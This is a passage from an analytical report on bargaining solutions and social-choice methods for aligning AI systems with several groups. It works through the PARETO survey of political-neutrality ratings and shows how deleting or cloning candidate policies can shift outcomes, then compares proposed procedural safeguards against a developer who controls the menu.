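The researchers then ran the budget task with 746 human participants. On average, participants changed their preferred allocations by 13.9 percentage points when an agent represented them and by 15.4 points when they joined the discussion themselves. These results suggest that consulting people can change their valuations, which bargaining theory usually holds fixed when the menu changes.

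### How wide is a model-written menu?

A menu written by language models may omit the policies that some groups would like best. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that models' default responses under-represent the range of possible ones. The finding comes from the research behind Community Alignment, a dataset of people's preferences among model responses.

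Habermolt gives some related evidence on how similar agents' texts are. When agents wrote opinions from their stored memory of a user, the opinions in a deliberation had an average similarity of 0.745, where 1 means identical representations. In the most extreme case, 36 of 54 of these opinions began with the same phrase. Opinions written after an interview on the topic were more varied, averaging 0.649, though there were only 33 of them. Opinions from agents hosted elsewhere were just as similar as those from other agents, even though the agents hosted elsewhere presumably ran on a wider range of models. These figures are for opinions rather than candidate statements, but the same agents write both.

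Some of the narrowing may come from the training companies do before release. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, gave models 20 business dilemmas, each with one option that fit the values companies train into their models and another that served a commercial goal. In one, a food company finds contamination that is below the legal limit but rising, and must decide whether to halt production. Park then added pressure, such as a warning of imminent bankruptcy, and recorded how often a model that had favored the values-based option switched to the commercial one.

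An open Llama model switched in 67% of such cases before this training and in 9% after it. A small GPT model switched in 25% and a small Claude model in 2%. Refusing to switch may be right when food is becoming contaminated, but a developer who asks a single model for candidates may get few that conflict with the model's training. This evidence is indirect because Park's models chose between two given options instead of proposing their own.

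### Eight answers to a political question

Stray and colleagues asked people to rate a menu of AI answers to contested political questions, and released the ratings as a dataset called PARETO. They define a politically neutral answer as one with maximum equal approval. To find it, they discard every dominated answer, then choose the remaining answer with the smallest gap between the two sides' approval.

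The researchers picked 20 issues that divide Americans, including abortion, gun control and carbon taxes. For each issue, they prepared ten prompts, ranging from neutral questions to strongly partisan ones, and adapted nearly all of them from Reddit posts. Each prompt received eight answers, 1,600 in total. Five of the eight were the default answers of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick. The researchers instructed GPT-5.4 to write the other three, two arguing for opposite sides and one presenting both.

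For the balanced answer, GPT-5.4 had to shorten its own two one-sided answers to one paragraph each, of equal length, add a brief opening and closing, and keep the whole answer within 150 words. The researchers varied which side came first.

The researchers recruited 7,434 Americans online. Each participant stated a position on four randomly chosen issues, then read one answer on each issue and rated it on seven statements, which produced 208,152 ratings. The main results use agreement with "I approve of this AI response", scored from 0 (strong disagreement) to 1 (strong agreement). The table gives average approval across the 20 issues and the share of issues on which each answer won under their rule.

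| Answer | Conservative approval | Liberal approval | Issues won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced (GPT) | 0.68 | 0.69 | 60% |
| Claude default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 10% |
| Gemini default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 15% |
| GPT default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 15% |
| Grok default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0% |
| Llama default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0% |
| Conservative (GPT) | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0% |
| Liberal (GPT) | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0% |

Every issue had at least one answer with approval above 0.60 from both sides. On average, people's approval of the balanced answer was less than 10% below their approval of an answer written for their own side. The gap was larger on some issues, reaching 26% for conservatives on abortion and 14% for liberals on moving police funding to social services.

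On most issues, therefore, the winner was an answer that the researchers had designed and added to the menu. The table also shows that the default answers varied little. Average conservative approval for the five companies' models ranged only from 0.59 to 0.64, whereas approval for GPT alone ranged from 0.47 to 0.74 when it was told which side to take. These averages hide some variety, since Grok leaned liberal on some issues and conservative on others.

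The issue-by-issue results are less certain than the averages. About 186 people rated each type of answer on each issue, or roughly 93 per side if the sides were equally large (own calculation), so small differences in approval on a single issue could be due to chance.

### Deleting an answer that would have lost

We can use the averages to compare the three bargaining solutions if we treat approval as utility and suppose that a developer must choose one type of answer for all 20 issues, without lotteries. We also need a fallback, which the survey did not measure. Refusing to answer would be a natural one, but the menu did not include a deliberate refusal. Suppose instead that the fallback is fixed at 0.47 for conservatives and 0.48 for liberals, the approval each side gave to the answer written for its opponents.

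All three solutions then select the balanced answer. It gives each side a gain of 0.21, so its Nash product is 0.0441, compared with 0.0374 for Claude's default. Each side could gain at most 0.27, so the balanced answer gives each 78% of its maximum, while Claude's default gives conservatives only 63% (own calculations).

Now suppose the developer deletes the one-sided conservative answer, which had no chance of winning. The largest gain available to conservatives falls from 0.27 to 0.21, so the balanced answer now gives conservatives 100% of their largest available gain and liberals 78% of theirs. Claude's default gives both sides 81%, so it wins under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Conservative approval falls from 0.68 to 0.64, and liberal approval rises from 0.69 to 0.70. The balanced answer still wins under the Nash and egalitarian solutions.

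The table shows what happens under other deletions and fallbacks (own calculations).

| Answer deleted | Fallback | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Fixed | Balanced | Balanced | Balanced |
| Conservative | Fixed | Balanced | Claude | Balanced |
| Liberal | Fixed | Balanced | Balanced | Balanced |
| Conservative and liberal | Fixed | Balanced | Balanced | Balanced |
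| Balanced | Fixed | Claude | Claude | Claude |
| Conservative | Worst listed values | Balanced | Claude | GPT default |
| Conservative | Uniform draw | Claude | Claude | Claude |

Deleting the liberal answer and deleting the conservative one have different effects, because the default answers lean liberal. Without the liberal answer, liberals can still get 0.72 from GPT's default, slightly less than the 0.75 they get from the liberal answer. Conservatives have no similar substitute among the defaults.

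Leaving out the balanced answer changes the outcome under all three solutions. Conservatives lose 0.04 and liberals gain 0.01, so a developer who sided with liberals could benefit by never asking for a balanced answer. The outcome would be the same if the developer collected only the five default answers.

The last two rows use fallbacks that depend on the menu. If the fallback is each side's lowest approval for any listed answer, deleting the conservative answer raises the liberal fallback from 0.48 to 0.61. The egalitarian solution then switches to GPT's default, and conservative approval drops to 0.60.

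If the fallback is a uniform draw from the menu, the same deletion raises liberals' expected approval under the fallback to 0.694. Their approval of the balanced answer is 0.69, now just below the fallback, so it can't be the outcome under any of the solutions. Claude's default is the only answer that both sides prefer to the draw.

But that difference of 0.004 is smaller than the possible rounding error in the published averages, so the switch in the last row may not be real. The Kalai–Smorodinsky switch with a fixed fallback could also be due to rounding. If the exact conservative averages were 0.636 for Claude's default and 0.684 for the balanced answer, the balanced answer would still win (own calculation). Rounding cannot explain the egalitarian switch to GPT's default.

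Averaging over issues is another limitation because it treats all 20 as one package, although a developer could choose a different type of answer for abortion than for carbon taxes. A deletion that matters for the average might matter on only a few individual issues, or on none.

Approval ratings may also not be utilities in the sense that bargaining theory requires. Using them that way assumes that moving from "disagree" to "neutral" is worth as much as moving from "agree" to "strongly agree", and nobody tested this by asking participants to choose between gambles. The choice of question also matters. When participants rated whether an answer was fair, the balanced answer scored at most 2% lower on average than one written for their own side. If fairness ratings were the utilities, deleting the conservative answer would hardly change the best result available to conservatives (own derivation).

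### Equal approval on a finite menu

Stray and colleagues expect the range of possible answers to be almost continuous, because small changes in wording can shift approval slightly. If so, and if each side has some answer it likes more than the other side does, exactly one undominated answer has equal approval from both sides. Their rule then picks the same answer as the egalitarian solution with a fallback of zero approval, which satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives (own derivation).

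But a survey can test only a few answers, and there may be none with exactly equal approval. The rule then picks the answer with the smallest gap, and this choice can depend on the answers it rejects. Suppose the menu has three answers (own example).

| Answer | Approval from side 1 | Approval from side 2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.08 |
| Second | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.14 |
| Third | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0 |

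The third answer has no gap, but the rule discards it because both sides prefer the second. The rule then chooses the first answer over the second because the first has a smaller gap. If someone deletes the second answer, nothing dominates the third, so the third wins. This violates IIA, because the first answer won on the full menu and is still available. Side 2 gains 0.03 from the deletion even though it loses the answer it liked best.

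The rule's first choice is also hard to defend. Side 2 approves of the second answer much more than the first, side 1 approves of it only 0.04 less, and both sides rate it above 0.62. If the fallback is zero approval, the second answer is the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solution (own calculation).

Stray and colleagues tried two other ways of comparing undominated answers. One uses the ratio of the two approval scores instead of their difference, and it makes the same choices in this example, so it also violates IIA. The other chooses the answer with the highest approval from whichever side likes it less. This is the egalitarian solution for a menu without lotteries, with zero approval as the fallback, so deleting a losing answer cannot change its choice (own derivation).

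On the PARETO data, the balanced answer won 60% of issues under all three versions of the scoring rule. The version based on the less satisfied side gave Claude's default one more issue and Gemini's one fewer, but the totals were otherwise the same. The choice of scoring rule thus made little difference for these eight answers. The researchers did not compare shorter menus, but anyone could do so issue by issue with the ratings they released.

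## Which procedural safeguards have been proposed, and what does each prevent?

If only one policy can be deployed, a developer who favors group 1 can leave the even-handed compromise, c, off the list and get e adopted. This works under all three solutions, so protection has to come from how the list is drawn up. Researchers have proposed opening the list to the public, as well as guarantees that extend beyond any list. Most designed their proposals for votes or public consultations, so the proposals need to be checked against a bargaining formula.

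### Public nomination

The simplest remedy is to let anyone add a policy, as Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project did when they collected rules for a chatbot. Once group 2 can nominate c, the developer gains nothing by not proposing it. But this works only for policies that someone outside the company thinks of. If c depends on an unpublished technique for recognizing warning signs, group 2 will not know to ask for it.

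Open nomination also lets in clones and decoys, and the damage they do depends on the formula. With a fixed fallback, exact clones change none of the three outcomes, and a losing nomination cannot change the Nash or egalitarian outcome. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is more exposed to extreme policies. On the menu of a, b, c and e, adding a policy worth (12, 0) moved its outcome to (7.78, 6.48). If group 2 responds with a policy worth (0, 12), the outcome returns to about (7.06, 7.06) (own calculation). Each group therefore has a reason to nominate an extreme policy, and would lose out if only the other group did so, which makes open nomination better suited to the Nash solution.

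Somebody must also screen the nominations, because a user might propose something nobody can build, such as an assistant that never makes a mistake. Whoever does the screening regains some of the power to remove policies that could be built.

### Who sets the remit

Someone has to decide what question a process will address before anyone can nominate a policy. The AI & Democracy Foundation's *Who decides the remit for a deliberative process?* (2026) treats this choice as agenda setting. The remit is the instruction that defines which decision a public process has to make, and sometimes what form the answer must take.

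The foundation also maintains the Democracy Levels, a scale of how much power an organization has handed over. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) introduced the scale. The last column of the table is this report's own application of it to menus.

| Level | Role of the public process | Menu move that becomes harder |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None |
| 1 | Advises on a question the developer chose | None |
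| 2 | Writes a complete decision, which takes effect unless the developer amends or vetoes it under rules set in advance | Improvised deletions |
| 3 | Makes a binding decision within its remit, if the decision is feasible | Vetoing an unwelcome winner |
| 4 | Starts automatically when a preset condition is met | Never raising a question |
| 5 | Also decides when and how such processes run | Narrowing the remit |

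Ovadya and colleagues place Anthropic's public constitution at Level 1. They say it could have reached Level 2 if Anthropic had decided beforehand how it would merge, reword, accept and reject the public's statements. Setting these rules in advance would make it harder to invent a reason for removing an inconvenient policy after seeing how people voted.

The framework comes with a questionnaire, the Democratic System Card. One question is whether the public has enough representation in *proposing* decisions as well as in making them. Others concern manipulation and whether outsiders can verify what happened. These questions help an auditor find out who controls the menu, but a high level alone guarantees little. A Level 3 process could bind the developer to the winner from a list containing only e (own example). Ovadya and colleagues warn that moving up the levels with a deficient process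 can bind an organization to a bad decision.

### Asking for the best possible statement

*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) proposes replacing a fixed list of options with a language model's search over all possible statements. The paper gives the example of the Brexit referendum, which offered only the status quo or a clean break with the European Union. Intermediate options could not win, even if more people might have supported them.

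- A *discriminative query* predicts how much a particular person would value a particular statement, based on what that person has written or answered.
- A *generative query* takes a group of people and a number r. It returns the statement, out of all possible ones, that makes the r-th highest utility in the group as large as possible.

For a group of 20, setting r to 20 gives the statement that makes the least satisfied reader as satisfied as possible. Setting r to 1 gives a statement that suits one person very well but might annoy everyone else.

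The method produces several statements that together represent a population. With 100 people and five statements, the first generative query covers all 100 people and sets r to 20. The method then assigns the resulting statement to the 20 people who value it most and repeats the search among the other 80.

This guarantees balanced justified representation, which means that if some possible statement would give at least 20 people a utility of θ or more, at least one of them is assigned a statement worth at least θ to that person. In the first round that removes any of these people, all of them are still present when the model searches, so it could return that statement. The statement it does return must therefore give each of the 20 people removed in that round at least θ (own derivation).

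The guarantee covers statements nobody has written yet, provided that the model answers every query perfectly. Real models make mistakes, so Fish and colleagues test the queries separately. In the 2023 trial, they asked 100 Americans how far chatbots should adapt to their users and condensed the answers into five statements. In a new sample of 100 people, 75% said one of the statements captured their view "perfectly" and 18% said "mostly". In a second trial, on abortion policy, 84 of 100 people felt "excellently" or "exceptionally" represented by the statement assigned to them. The results are good for such a divisive question, but we can't tell from either figure whether the model missed a statement that people would have liked more.

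The guarantee is also much weaker when only one policy can be adopted. A coalition then has to include everybody, and the condition holds as long as one person does well enough. In the running example, policy a would pass, because group 1 values it at 10 and no policy gives both groups more than 7. The procedure itself does better than its guarantee, because it maximizes the lowest utility and returns c, as the egalitarian solution does with a fallback of zero (own derivation). Both need a common utility scale.

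### A veto against unlimited statements

Another guarantee gives every minority veto power in proportion to its size. Hervé Moulin introduced this idea, the proportional veto core, in 1981 for elections with a fixed list of candidates. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026), by Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, extends it to an unlimited number of possible statements drawn from a generator such as a language model.

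Let T be a coalition among n voters, and let μ(S) be the probability that the generator produces a statement from the set S. The coalition blocks a statement x if all its members prefer every statement in S to x, and

μ(S) > 1 − |T|/n + ε.

The core contains the statements that no coalition blocks. When ε is zero, 30% of the voters can block x if they all prefer the same set of more than 70% of the statements to it. A positive ε makes blocking harder. Without it, the core can be empty, because with infinitely many statements there may always be another that everybody likes a little better.

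Suppose the two groups of health users are equally large and the generator produces a, b and c equally often. Group 1 prefers a and c, which together make up two thirds of the statements, to b, so it can block b. Group 2 can block a for the same reason, and nobody can block c (own calculation).

To find a statement in the core, the procedure draws a large sample from the generator. It then picks a voter at random, removes that voter's least favorite statement from the sample, and repeats this until one is left. The remaining statement cannot be blocked within the sample because each voter in a coalition has already used one veto on a statement they like less. The number of draws and vetoes required grows roughly as 1/ε², regardless of population size. Chooi and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better in the worst case.

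Even so, for ε = 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, the formula requires about 10,800 statements and almost as many vetoes. A voter might have to find the worst of 10,800 statements, and replacing the vetoes with two-way comparisons would take about 58 million answers (own calculations). In practice, a model would have to answer for the voters, and the guarantee would then apply to the preferences it predicted.

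Much smaller samples worked in simulations. Chooi and colleagues had GPT-5 mini play 100 voters with various backgrounds, who ranked 100 statements on each of six political topics. Each method used only 20 voters and 20 statements. The researchers calculated the smallest ε at which the method's choice belonged to the core for the full population, so a lower ε is better.

| Method | Mean ε, abortion | Mean ε, healthcare |
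|---|---|---|
| Veto procedure | 0.0008 | 0.0003 |
| Borda count | 0.0075 | 0.0005 |
| Schulze method | 0.0108 | 0.0030 |
| Plurality | 0.0865 | 0.0158 |
| Random statement | 0.0609 | 0.0082 |

A language model that wrote the common statement directly did fairly well on the mixed population. When all the voters were conservative, its mean ε on abortion rose to 0.28 with only the topic as input, and was still 0.11 with descriptions of the 20 voters. The veto procedure's stayed at 0.0013. This is a good reason not to rely on a model alone to write the compromise, though simulated voters are weaker evidence than real ones.

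### Control over the generator

The veto procedure stops a developer from hand-picking a short list, but whoever controls the generator can still influence the result. If the generator produces policy a 60% of the time and policies b and c 20% each, group 1 can block both b and c, while group 2 can no longer block a. The core then contains only a, although neither group's preferences have changed (own calculation). Copies of a policy have the same effect if the generator counts them separately.

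Chooi and colleagues accept this sensitivity and reject immunity to clones as a goal. They imagine a model that produces 99 neutral statements and one statement that insults a minority. If voters consider the neutral statements interchangeable, a clone-proof majority rule treats them as a single option, and a slight majority can elect the insult. Under the veto core, any group with more than 1% of the voters can block the insult (own calculation). A bargaining solution instead protects the minority by excluding any outcome the minority considers worse than the fallback.

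Chooi and colleagues want a distribution of statements that voters broadly accept. They suggest using a model without the usual training for release, or sampling a voter at random and writing a statement from that person's perspective. The second option would make it harder for a developer to flood the list, because a group's share of the statements would depend on its share of the population. But the developer would still choose the model that writes them. The core may also contain several statements, and Chooi and colleagues suggest choosing the one with the best Borda score if it does. If the generator produces a, b, c and e equally often, c and e are both in the core, so the developer could still choose between the two policies that matter most in the running example (own calculation).

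### Every policy as a candidate

For simpler AI systems, the whole range of possible behavior can serve as the menu. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) uses a Markov decision process, a model of an environment that moves between states as a system takes actions. A policy sets the probability of each action in each state. How often a policy leads to each state and action determines its position in a geometric body called the occupancy polytope. The volume of a region measures how many policies it contains.

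A person can rank a policy against infinitely many others by the share of them, measured by volume, that they like no better. A policy is *q-quantile fair* if this share is at least q for everyone. Alamdari and colleagues prove that a policy with q of at least 1/e, or about 37%, always exists, however many people there are and whatever they want. The center of the polytope achieves this while ignoring everyone's preferences, so their algorithm searches for the policy with the highest possible q. Doubling one person's rewards does not change the result, since it leaves that person's ranking unchanged.

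They tested the method on a problem in which an inspector monitors five warehouses but can visit only one at a time. In one scenario, each of five people cared about a different warehouse, and their rewards were on different scales. The Gini index, which is zero when everyone does equally well, was 0.02 under the quantile method, 0.29 under the egalitarian rule, which maximizes the lowest reward, and 0.44 when the algorithm maximized the sum. The comparison slightly disadvantages the egalitarian rule, which is meant for rewards on a common scale.

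Such a menu includes every compromise that the available actions can produce. But the designer still chooses the actions, and duplicate actions change the volumes. Suppose there is one state and the assistant can only give a direct answer (a) or a referral (b). The fairest policy is a coin toss, worth (5,5). If the designer lists the direct answer twice, most policies choose it more often than the referral. The fairest policy then gives direct answers 71% of the time, and the outcome is (7.07, 2.93). Each group still prefers it to half of all policies (own calculation). The three bargaining solutions are safer on this point because they would stay at (5,5).

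Alamdari and colleagues say the method needs better algorithms to go beyond thousands of people, states and actions. Their experiments had 243 states and six actions, while the number of possible conversations with a chatbot is vastly larger.

### Near-duplicates in reward learning

Duplicates can also distort the valuations that go into a bargain. The standard method of reward learning gives each answer x the score r(x) that minimizes

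−Σ p(x ≻ y) log[eʳ⁽ˣ⁾ / (eʳ⁽ˣ⁾ + eʳ⁽ʸ⁾)] + (λ/2) Σ r(x)²,

where p(x ≻ y) is the share of annotators' comparisons in which x beat y. The first sum rewards scores that fit the data, and the second keeps them from growing without limit. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, show that adding near-duplicates can greatly change the scores. The reason is that this method ranks answers by their average win rate, as the Borda count does, and each duplicate adds another opponent to the average.

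Suppose 35% of annotators rank the health policies b, c, a, another 25% rank them b, a, c, and 40% rank them c, a, b. When comparing two policies, annotators always pick the one they rank higher, and they choose at random if the two are identical. The table therefore counts each policy's comparison with itself as half a win (own calculations).

| Policy | Average win rate | After adding a copy of a |
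|---|---|---|
| a | 38.3% | 41.3% |
| b | 56.7% | 57.5% |
| c | 55.0% | 60.0% |

Adding a copy of policy a, the least popular, moves the highest score from b to c, even though 60% of annotators prefer b to c. The copy helps c more than b because c beats a more often than b does.

Procaccia and colleagues propose giving less weight to answers that resemble others in the data and more weight to unusual ones. In the table, halving the weights of a and its copy would restore the original win rates (own calculation). They prove that their method is robust to approximate clones, which are answers that are close together on some distance measure and that every annotator values similarly. In a test with language models as annotators, adding near-copies changed the standard method's scores significantly more than the weighted method's.

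The method assumes that nearby answers have similar value to everyone. That is reasonable when an adjective is replaced by a synonym, but less so when a few extra words recommend the company's paid telehealth service, which groups may value very differently (own example). The weighting also cannot restore a missing answer. Procaccia and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the average of people's rewards from pairwise comparisons, even with two annotators and two answers. Even that average would not be enough for a bargaining formula, which needs separate utilities for each group.

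### A candidate set that operators can adjust

*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) makes the candidate set an explicit setting. The system first learns a separate reward model for each of many people. For each question, a language model writes several candidate answers, a jury of these reward models ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. The developer periodically collects new preferences and adds jurors to keep up with changing values.

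Freedman describes the jury, the candidate set and the voting rule as "transparent control surfaces that operators can adjust". An auditor can inspect each juror's ranking and see how the rule turned the rankings into a decision, which is much harder when a single reward model combines everyone's judgments. But this transparency doesn't limit what operators can choose. In the experiments, a language model wrote candidates that varied along moral dimensions chosen in advance, and Freedman leaves better methods of selecting candidates to future work.

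The main voting rule is instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first-place votes and transfers those votes to each voter's next remaining choice. Freedman chose it because near-copies of an option do not split the vote. In the earlier example, c lost to b under plurality after the chair added c′, a reworded version of c. Under instant runoff, c is eliminated with 25 votes, its votes go to c′, and c′ beats b by 55 to 45.

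A voting rule that is immune to clones can still be vulnerable to decoys. Suppose 40 jurors rank the policies a, c, b, another 35 rank them b, c, a, and 25 rank them c, b, a. With only b and c on the list, c wins by 65 to 35. If the operator adds a, c has the fewest first choices and drops out first, and b then beats a by 60 to 40 (own example). Adding a losing policy has changed the winner, which could not happen under the Nash solution with a fixed fallback.

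Freedman argues that the design limits a strategic AI because the AI can only propose a slate, while the jury and the rule decide. This protects against a model that tries to score well on one flawed reward model, but it protects much less if the model can choose the slate freely, since a jury that receives only versions of e has to elect one of them.

### What the published proposals block

The table compares the proposals on the two moves they mainly address (own assessment).

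| Proposal | Withholding a compromise | Adding copies | What the developer may still control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public nomination | Blocked if someone nominates it | Not blocked | Screening |
| Democracy Levels | Harder from Level 2 upward | Depends on preset rules | The remit, until Level 5 |
| Generative social choice | Blocked if the model can find it | Harmless | The model and the utility scale |
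| Proportional veto core | Blocked if the generator produces it often enough | Can shift the result | The generator |
| Policy aggregation | Blocked if the actions allow it | Copied actions can shift the result | The list of actions |
| Clone-robust weighting | Not blocked | Limited effect | The answers and the distance measure |
| Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment | Visible only if outsiders know the missing option | Harmless under instant runoff | The candidates, jury and rule |

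For the health assistant, the most useful combination is probably public nomination and a policy-generating model that the developer does not control. The public can nominate compromises the model would miss, and the model can draft others that nobody has thought of. Most of the surplus policies this adds to the menu would not change the Nash solution.

### Measures that follow from the axioms

Some further safeguards follow from the axioms of the three solutions and the calculations above, but they are not published proposals for AI systems.

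**Fixing the fallback before anyone writes the list of candidate policies** prevents cloned or deleted policies from changing the outcome by shifting the fallback. The developer could still choose a fallback that favors group 1, such as launching the interim assistant, which is worth 6 to group 1 and 2 to group 2, so someone independent should set it.

**If the formula is Kalai–Smorodinsky, the ideal point can be fixed too.** If an outside panel estimates that each group's best real result is worth 10, the formula divides both groups' gains by 10, whatever is on the menu. Deleting b from the menu of a, b, c and e then no longer helps group 1, and neither does adding an extreme policy that is not chosen. In effect, the rule becomes a proportional solution, so both groups gain or lose together when the menu changes, and it can waste benefits as the egalitarian solution does. The panel now has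 the influence that the menu's author had. If it puts group 1's best result at 20, the outcome moves from c to e (own calculations).

**The developer should publish every deletion with the reason for it.** The closest published proposal is Ovadya and colleagues' recommendation to set criteria in advance. To tell whether a deletion mattered, outsiders also need to know how the groups valued the deleted policy, so the developer should collect the groups' ratings before removing anything except exact duplicates and obvious nonsense.

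With those ratings, and when lotteries are available, the earlier test for a new policy can also check whether deleting one changed the Nash outcome. For each group, the deleted policy's value is divided by the value of the present outcome, and the deletion mattered if the two ratios add up to more than 2. If c was deleted and the outcome is e, at (10,5), the sum for c is 7/10 + 7/5 = 2.1, so the deletion mattered. If a was deleted and the outcome is (8.75, 5.83), the sum for a is 1.14, so the deletion did not matter (own calculations).

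One safeguard is to recompute the outcome with each policy removed in turn. The table shows the results for the menu of a, b, c and e, with lotteries allowed and the fallback at (0,0) (own calculations).

| Policy removed | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (8.75, 5.83) | (7, 7) | (7, 7) |
| a | (8.75, 5.83) | (7, 7) | (7, 7) |
| b | (8.75, 5.83) | (8.54, 5.98) | (7, 7) |
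| c | (10, 5) | (6.67, 6.67) | (6.67, 6.67) |
| e | (7, 7) | (7, 7) | (7, 7) |

A change in the outcome is not in itself a sign of abuse. Removing c or e changes the Nash outcome because both have a real chance of adoption. The Kalai–Smorodinsky result for b is questionable because removing b, which had no chance of adoption, lowers group 2's payoff by more than one unit. An auditor should then make sure that b stays on the list and ask whether the developer could really build it.

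Removing policies one at a time can miss joint effects, such as the shift in the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome when a and e are both removed. With ten policies, testing the removal of each policy and each pair takes 55 calculations, which is a trivial amount of computing. But the test covers only policies that somebody has listed and the groups have rated.
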